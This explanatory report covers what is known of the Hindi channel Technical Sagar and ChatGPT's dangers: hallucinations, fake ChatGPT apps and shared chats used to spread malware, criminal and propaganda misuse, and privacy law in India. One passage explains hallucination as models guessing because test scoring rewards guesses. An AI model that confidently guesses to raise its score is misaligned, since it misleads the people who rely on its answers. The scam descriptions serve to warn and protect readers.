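# Technical Sagar on ChatGPT and Generative AI: Uses, Misuse and Dangers

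## The channel and its account of what ChatGPT can do

Technical Sagar is a Hindi-language YouTube channel about cybersecurity, hacking and internet fraud. Its host, Abhishek Sagar, is an ethical hacker, someone who looks for weaknesses in computer systems so that they can be fixed. The channel had close to three million subscribers in the spring of 2023, a few months after the chatbot ChatGPT came out and drew wide public interest to AI.

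This report could not establish what the channel has told those subscribers about ChatGPT. Searches of Wikipedia, recent news and the web, the last in English, Hindi and Hindi written in Latin letters, found no video, transcript, interview or news report in which the channel discusses ChatGPT or any later AI tool. The searches were not exhaustive and did not reach the channel's own YouTube page, so such videos may well exist. Without them, this report cannot test any claims the channel may have made about the tools' abilities or about jobs.

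### The channel and its audience

Two sources name the host as Abhishek Sagar. India TV, in an undated list of technology channels probably from about 2018, calls Sagar a known ethical hacker who tries to educate people about the internet. technosagar420's *Top 5 Tech YouTube Channels in India (2023)* (2023), an amateur blog post, places the channel in Delhi. Neither mentions any qualifications or employer. Sagar Sinha, who has a similar name, seems to be someone else. Qoruz describes Sinha as a finance educator, corporate trainer and motivational speaker.

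The blog post is also the only source for the channel's start date, 20 December 2014. The same post says that another channel, Technical Guruji, started on 18 October 2015, one day before the date given by vidIQ, an analytics company that draws on public YouTube data. This suggests that the post's date for Technical Sagar is about right too.

Technical Guruji is easy to confuse with Technical Sagar because the names are similar and both channels are in Hindi. Gaurav Chaudhary, who runs Technical Guruji, mostly reviews phones and other gadgets and has a far larger audience. When India TV compiled its list, Technical Guruji had almost 9.4 million subscribers and Technical Sagar almost 1.4 million. By April 2023, according to technosagar420, the figures were 22.9 million and 2.96 million.

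The channel also stands out for its subjects, which the blog post says include hacking, online scams and the dark web (sites that people can reach only with special software). The post praises the channel for covering frauds that others neglect. It also says that Abhishek Sagar sells hacking courses, but advises readers not to buy them because YouTube has plenty of free lessons. The post came out five months after ChatGPT's release and does not mention AI among the channel's topics. This is weak evidence that the channel had not covered AI, because such a short description could easily leave out a few recent videos.

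### ChatGPT and why it makes things up

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. It is a form of generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. GPT stands for Generative Pre-trained Transformer, as Simplilearn's *How to Use ChatGPT For Beginners 2025* explains. This is a type of large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the user's request, calculates a probability for every token that could follow, selects one (usually one of the more likely ones), adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" gets nearly all the probability. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that the tokens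 that came next in the training text receive higher probabilities. Further training, often on answers that people have rated, makes the model respond to questions rather than merely continue them.

A fluent answer can be false because likely text is not always true. Famous facts appear often in the training material, so likely text about them is mostly true. The birthday of an obscure person may appear once or never, yet the model can still produce a date, and a wrong date fits the sentence as well as the right one. A false statement that an AI system presents as fact is called a hallucination. Scoring can make the problem worse. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores on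 such tests end up encouraging guesses. If the test also took away a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the score only when the model was more likely right than wrong. Web search helps chatbots with obscure facts, though they can still rely on a bad page or misread a good one.

Newer models know much more than those of 2022, but they still guess. Figures for how often they guess are easy to misread because they may leave out the questions a model got right. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 12 and declines to answer 8, a tester may report that it guessed on 60% of the questions it could not answer correctly. This means it guessed on 12 of those 20 questions, not that 60% of all its answers were wrong.

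ChatGPT's range of uses has also grown. Coursera's *What Is ChatGPT?* lists basic uses such as writing a story, answering a question, working in several languages, and making a text more or less formal. The chatbot can also ask the user to clarify a request and take account of earlier turns in the conversation. OpenAI Academy's *Basics of ChatGPT* (2025), a beginners' lesson taught in Hindi, also covers spoken conversation, dictation, video calls, making posters and mockups, and a four-part method for writing a prompt, the request a user gives the chatbot. A video from early 2023 that described ChatGPT as a text-only tool would have been accurate at the time but out of date by the summer of 2025.

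## Warnings about fraud, malware, misinformation and privacy

No video of Technical Sagar's own warnings is on record, so the cases below come from security companies, news outlets, a government alert and OpenAI. They fall within the channel's usual subjects and show roughly what a sound warning about ChatGPT would have needed to cover at different times since 2023.

Criminals exploit ChatGPT in two main ways. Some promise ChatGPT, or help from it, but deliver malware, which is software written to steal data from a device, damage the device or take control of it. Others use the chatbot itself, for instance to write messages for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords, codes or money by posing as someone they trust). People can avoid the fake offers by being careful about where they get ChatGPT and what they do on pages that carry its name. But this doesn't protect them from scam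 messages written with ChatGPT, which can reach people who have never used a chatbot.

Early press warnings in India focused on ChatGPT itself. OrissaPOST's *From social media to ChatGPT, cyber criminals quick to adopt new tech* (2023), a news agency story from 19 February, warned of a new age of AI hacking. The victims in the story had fallen for older tricks, such as a fake lucky draw and a WhatsApp offer of easy returns. Its evidence about ChatGPT came from hacking forums, where criminals were discussing and advertising ways to misuse the chatbot. By then, a Facebook campaign was already using ChatGPT's name as bait.

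### ChatGPT's name as bait

Kumar (2023), in *How Threat Actors are Exploiting ChatGPT's Popularity to Spread Malware*, reports that by 27 March 2023 the Indian security company CloudSEK had found at least 25 websites imitating OpenAI's. CloudSEK also found that criminals had hijacked 13 Facebook pages or accounts to advertise a fake ChatGPT. Some of these carried Indian content, according to Outlook Business' *Malware Being Spread Through Facebook Ads Using ChatGPT's Popularity*.

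A Facebook user would see an advert offering the latest version of ChatGPT from a page called "ChatGPT OpenAI". The page used ChatGPT's logo as its profile picture and often had thousands of followers from its earlier use. The advert linked to a file on an imitation website or a legitimate service such as Google Drive. The file came with a password, which made the download look more official. It installed malware that could steal personal information and card details and spread to other computers through USB drives.

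The criminals followed the news closely. Eight of the 13 hijackings in Kumar's list date from the five days after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

CloudSEK's headline figure of more than 500,000 followers is the combined following of the hijacked pages, not a count of victims. Two pages account for 63% of it, while three others had 73 followers in total. The figure is a poor guide to how many people saw the offer, because adverts also reach people who do not follow a page. Kumar gives no figure for how many people installed the malware.

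In March 2023 ChatGPT had no app and ran in a web browser. OpenAI did not release a phone app until that May or a desktop app until 2024, so every "ChatGPT download" was fake, and knowing this would have protected the victims. Antivirus software was less dependable. When CloudSEK ran the malware through VirusTotal, which checks files with many security products at once, only 9 of 61 products flagged it.

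Now that a real desktop app exists, people have good reason to search for one. In a campaign that came to light on 29 May 2026, criminals bought Google adverts for searches such as "ChatGPT download", according to Hackread's *Fake ChatGPT Desktop App Ads Used to Push Password-Stealing Malware*. The adverts led to a page on chatgpt.com itself, where the criminals had used ChatGPT's shared-link feature to publish a fake service notice. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), an alert on an Azerbaijani government website, reports that the notice blamed heavy traffic for an outage of the web version and urged visitors to download the desktop app. The button took them to a second site, which imitated OpenAI's download page and offered malware for both Windows and Mac.

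Nobody had broken into OpenAI's systems. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* notes that the page had two buttons, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", which showed that it was not an official notice, but only to people who knew what the buttons meant. Automatic checks also had trouble, because most scanning tools trust a chatgpt.com address, as the security company Push Security warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign*. The second site also hid its contents from visitors who appeared to be security researchers. None of these accounts estimates the number of victims. The type of malware was unclear, though researchers suspected a program that steals data.

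Checking the web address is standard advice against phishing, but here it would have worked only on the second page. It would have been safer to ignore the advert and get the app from the device's official app store, or from OpenAI's own site by typing in the address.

Some attacks don't need a fake app. On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an infected Mac and found no phishing email or malicious installer. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the owner had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". Two links near the top of the results led to chats, one on ChatGPT's site and one on the site of Grok, a rival chatbot. The owner opened the ChatGPT link and found a real chat with numbered steps and assurances that the procedure was safe. Following one of the steps, the owner copied a command into Terminal, the Mac program that carries out typed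 instructions. The command installed malware that asked for the Mac's password and then targeted saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

An attacker had created the chat and made it public. The bad advice was deliberate, unlike a hallucination, and the real ChatGPT address made it seem credible. The Mac gave no warning because its built-in check on downloaded apps does not inspect commands that users paste in.

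Accounts differ on how the chats got to the top of the results. Huntress calls them highly ranked, but The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) reports that the ChatGPT link headed the sponsored results when the search was repeated. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) also attributes the traffic to adverts, so the attackers had probably paid for the position.

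Huntress describes one infection in detail but does not give the total number of infections. Several other searches, such as "free up storage on Mac", brought up the same kind of result. Ziyauddin (2025), in *Beware Of This ChatGPT And Grok Fraud*, reported that the ChatGPT chat was still visible in Google at least half a day after Huntress made the problem public.

Huntress advises users never to run Terminal commands from unfamiliar sources, even when they seem to come from a trusted one, and to be suspicious of any utility they do not fully understand that asks for a password. Following the first rule would have protected the owner in this case. The owner also did not need a command, because the Mac's storage settings show what is filling the disk and can remove much of it.

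In September 2026 Huntress found a campaign that combined the two tricks. Palmer (2026) reports in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* that it targeted people who searched Google for ChatGPT. The attackers created a custom GPT, a version of the chatbot that a user configures and shares, and named it "Plus 5.6" to pass it off as a new official model. It showed visitors a message that the servers were overloaded and sent them to a "backup" site, where a fake security check asked them to copy a command and run it on their Windows computer. Keverenge (2026) explains in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* that the malware could access files, the screen, the webcam and the microphone.

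This is the only one of the bait campaigns with a count of infections. Huntress counted more than 40 and tied two of them directly to custom GPTs, according to InternetUA's *Хакери ховають фейковий ChatGPT у рекламі Google і крадуть дані* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The true total is probably higher, since a security company mostly sees its own customers' computers. OpenAI removed the first fake model on 25 September, and researchers found a replacement two days later. OpenAI plans to close the custom GPT feature on 11 December 2026, which will shut off this route.

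In October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials* that other criminals were using the names of these three AI products in adverts to steal passwords and one-time login codes. They targeted advertisers' accounts, which they could presumably use to place more adverts.

### ChatGPT as a tool for criminals

The best evidence on this kind of misuse comes from OpenAI, which can see what people ask its models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes accounts that the company banned. One group, apparently Russian-speaking criminals, wanted help with software for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. Another group, which worked in Chinese, wrote phishing emails in several languages. Its targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks.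 A third group drafted Korean emails made to look like messages from government bodies or financial companies, often about cryptocurrency.

Ordinary people were more likely to encounter the investment scams, which OpenAI traced to networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One Cambodian network sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, and one text reached an OpenAI investigator, who could then follow the scam from the victim's side. The text invited the recipient to join a WhatsApp group whose name resembled that of a real investment firm. In the group, about six accounts discussed investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors, some confident and some nervous. The scammers had produced the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese all at once. Eventually the expert would suggest that the newcomer invest too.

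The people behind these scams used ChatGPT mostly to translate and to write messages and social media posts. The scam centre in Myanmar also used it for office work, such as drawing up schedules and assigning desks and dormitory places. Some of its workers asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online fraud. OpenAI found no sign that its models had given any of the hackers abilities they could not have got elsewhere. The models refused openly malicious requests, and the phishing groups mainly gained speed and better language.

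Better language makes scams harder to recognise, because clumsy spelling and grammar used to be a common sign of one. Signs of AI writing are not a reliable substitute, because scammers can remove them. One network told ChatGPT to leave out the long dashes that many people take as a mark of AI writing. A scammer cannot easily hide the request for money, a password or a code. Someone who gets such a request can check it through a phone number or website they already know. In India, they can also look up an investment adviser in the public register of the Securities and Exchange Board of India.

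OpenAI's report is limited because the company is describing its own product, can count only the accounts it caught, and cannot see what the criminals did elsewhere. The report gives no figures for victims or losses. Its finding about hackers' abilities concerns the models of 2025 and may no longer hold, because models have since become much better at programming.

OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than criminals use it to run them. The report does not explain how the company worked this out, and three times is the upper limit of the estimate. Asking a chatbot about a suspicious message is still a reasonable first step, as long as the user treats "this looks genuine" as a guess and checks before paying.

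### Misinformation

The same report covers an influence operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News", which originated in Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company. Its French-language material, aimed at Africa, praised Russia's role there and criticised France and the United States. It also produced English-language posts against Ukraine and its supporters. Its websites posed as news outlets.

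The operators gave ChatGPT long Russian texts and had it turn them into scripts for short news videos, translate the scripts into French, and add descriptions and hashtags. In the most elaborate cases, they split a script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to write a video prompt for each, apparently to feed into another company's video generator. The videos on TikTok and YouTube showed an AI-generated newsreader, usually between clips of real events.

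The operation drew little attention. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its videos did better, with fifty on YouTube drawing about 255,000 views in total and the most popular one on TikTok drawing 63,300. But OpenAI found no evidence that people had shared them more widely or that the news media had picked them up. OpenAI had rated the operation's reach higher in 2024, when the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. Later research suggested that the partnerships were fake and that the operators had used technical flaws to add material to those sites without the owners' knowledge.

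A single failed operation is weak evidence about AI propaganda in general, partly because more successful ones may be harder to catch, but it does show that making propaganda easily does not guarantee an audience. Another operation in the report spread a video that seemed to show the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, using drugs. The Philippine government had already denounced it as altered or a deepfake, which is AI-made video, image or audio that imitates a real person. OpenAI's models had not made the video, and most of the operation's posts got little or no response. Viewers can check whether established news outlets carry the same story, since a confident newsreader is now easy to generate.

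### Privacy and Indian law

People also give information away by typing it into the real ChatGPT. Outlook Business' *The Dangers of Sharing Financial Information On AI Sites Like AutoGPT, ChatGPT* advises Indian readers to keep mobile numbers, bank details and PAN (Indian tax number) card information out of AI tools. This is still good advice, including for suspicious messages that people paste in for checking.

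OpenAI stores users' chats on its servers. Under its terms as of late 2025, it could use chats from personal accounts, free or paid, to train later models unless the user had switched off "Improve the model for everyone" in the Data Controls settings. Switching it off affected only new chats, and OpenAI could still train on a conversation if the user rated an answer in it with a thumbs up or down. By default, OpenAI did not train on data from its business products.

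Two other features limited how long OpenAI kept the text. OpenAI left Temporary Chats out of the user's history and out of training, and deleted them within 30 days. Deleting an ordinary chat removed it from the account at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, unless the company had to keep it for legal or security reasons. For example, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI made the company keep deleted chats for several months in 2025. OpenAI revises its terms, so users should check the current settings before relying on any of this.

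Sharing a chat is a separate risk. As eWeek notes, anyone who has the link to a shared chat can view it.

Indian law gives users limited help for now. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies until May 2027 to meet the main duties. Companies will then generally need a person's consent to use their data, after a clear notice of what data they want and why, unless the Act allows another ground. They will have to protect the data, report breaches to the people affected and to a new Data Protection Board, and correct or erase data on request. They will need a parent's consent for users under 18. Fines can reach 2.5 billion rupees (250 crore). The Act also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in India, so it will apply to OpenAI.

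Until then, people in India mainly have an older provision of the Information Technology Act, which lets them claim compensation when a company's careless security exposes sensitive data, such as passwords or bank details, and causes them a loss. Neither law helps much against an anonymous criminal who has already copied someone's passwords.

### Fear and simple rules

Warnings can themselves mislead. Moneylife Foundation, an Indian non-profit that works on financial literacy, criticises self-styled cyber experts who spread alarm on social media. In one of its two examples, an expert promised that blocking an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) on WhatsApp gives "100% protection" from hackers. The other is a warning that a stranger whose phone you help to fix can capture your face, fingerprint and voice and use an AI clone to empty your bank account.

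The foundation replies that an IP address does not give anyone control of a phone, and that no single step makes a person completely safe. Phones store fingerprints and faces as encrypted templates, which a passer-by cannot easily copy. Its reply is less convincing about voices, because AI tools can now imitate a voice from a short recording. A copied voice would not normally let a scammer open a bank account, but it could help them pose as a relative.

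Moneylife Foundation also sees a commercial motive, because frightening posts spread faster than calm ones and many of the people behind them sell security services. The expert who gave the WhatsApp tip owns a cybersecurity business. The foundation argues that false alarms make people ignore real ones and can drive frightened people towards fake security products. It offers no data for these effects, but they are plausible, and the fake outage notice and fake security check described above relied on similar pressure. The foundation is right about which threats to prioritise. The frauds it lists as most common include phishing links, investment scams and "digital arrest", in which callers pose as police and frighten people into paying. All depend on deceiving the victim, as did the malware and investment scams described above.

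The foundation does not name Technical Sagar, and no available video shows the channel giving advice of this kind.

There is still a good case for blunt warnings. People usually meet a scam while they are busy with something else and have little time or knowledge to judge it. Ziyauddin advises readers not to paste a command unless they fully understand it, but the Mac owner with the full disk may well have felt that the chat had explained everything. "Never paste a command from a web page or a chat" is easier to follow, and it barely inconveniences most people because they rarely need to do so. Huntress gives nearly the same rule, and Moneylife Foundation itself flatly tells people not to install apps from unverified sources. The foundation's criticism doesn't apply to these rules because they give people something to act on without exaggerating the danger or promising complete safety.

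However, blunt rules can go out of date, and old videos stay on YouTube. Someone who learned in March 2023 that ChatGPT has no app would now miss out on the real one, which does little harm. But a viewer who learned that any page on chatgpt.com is safe would have been easy to fool with the fake outage notice.
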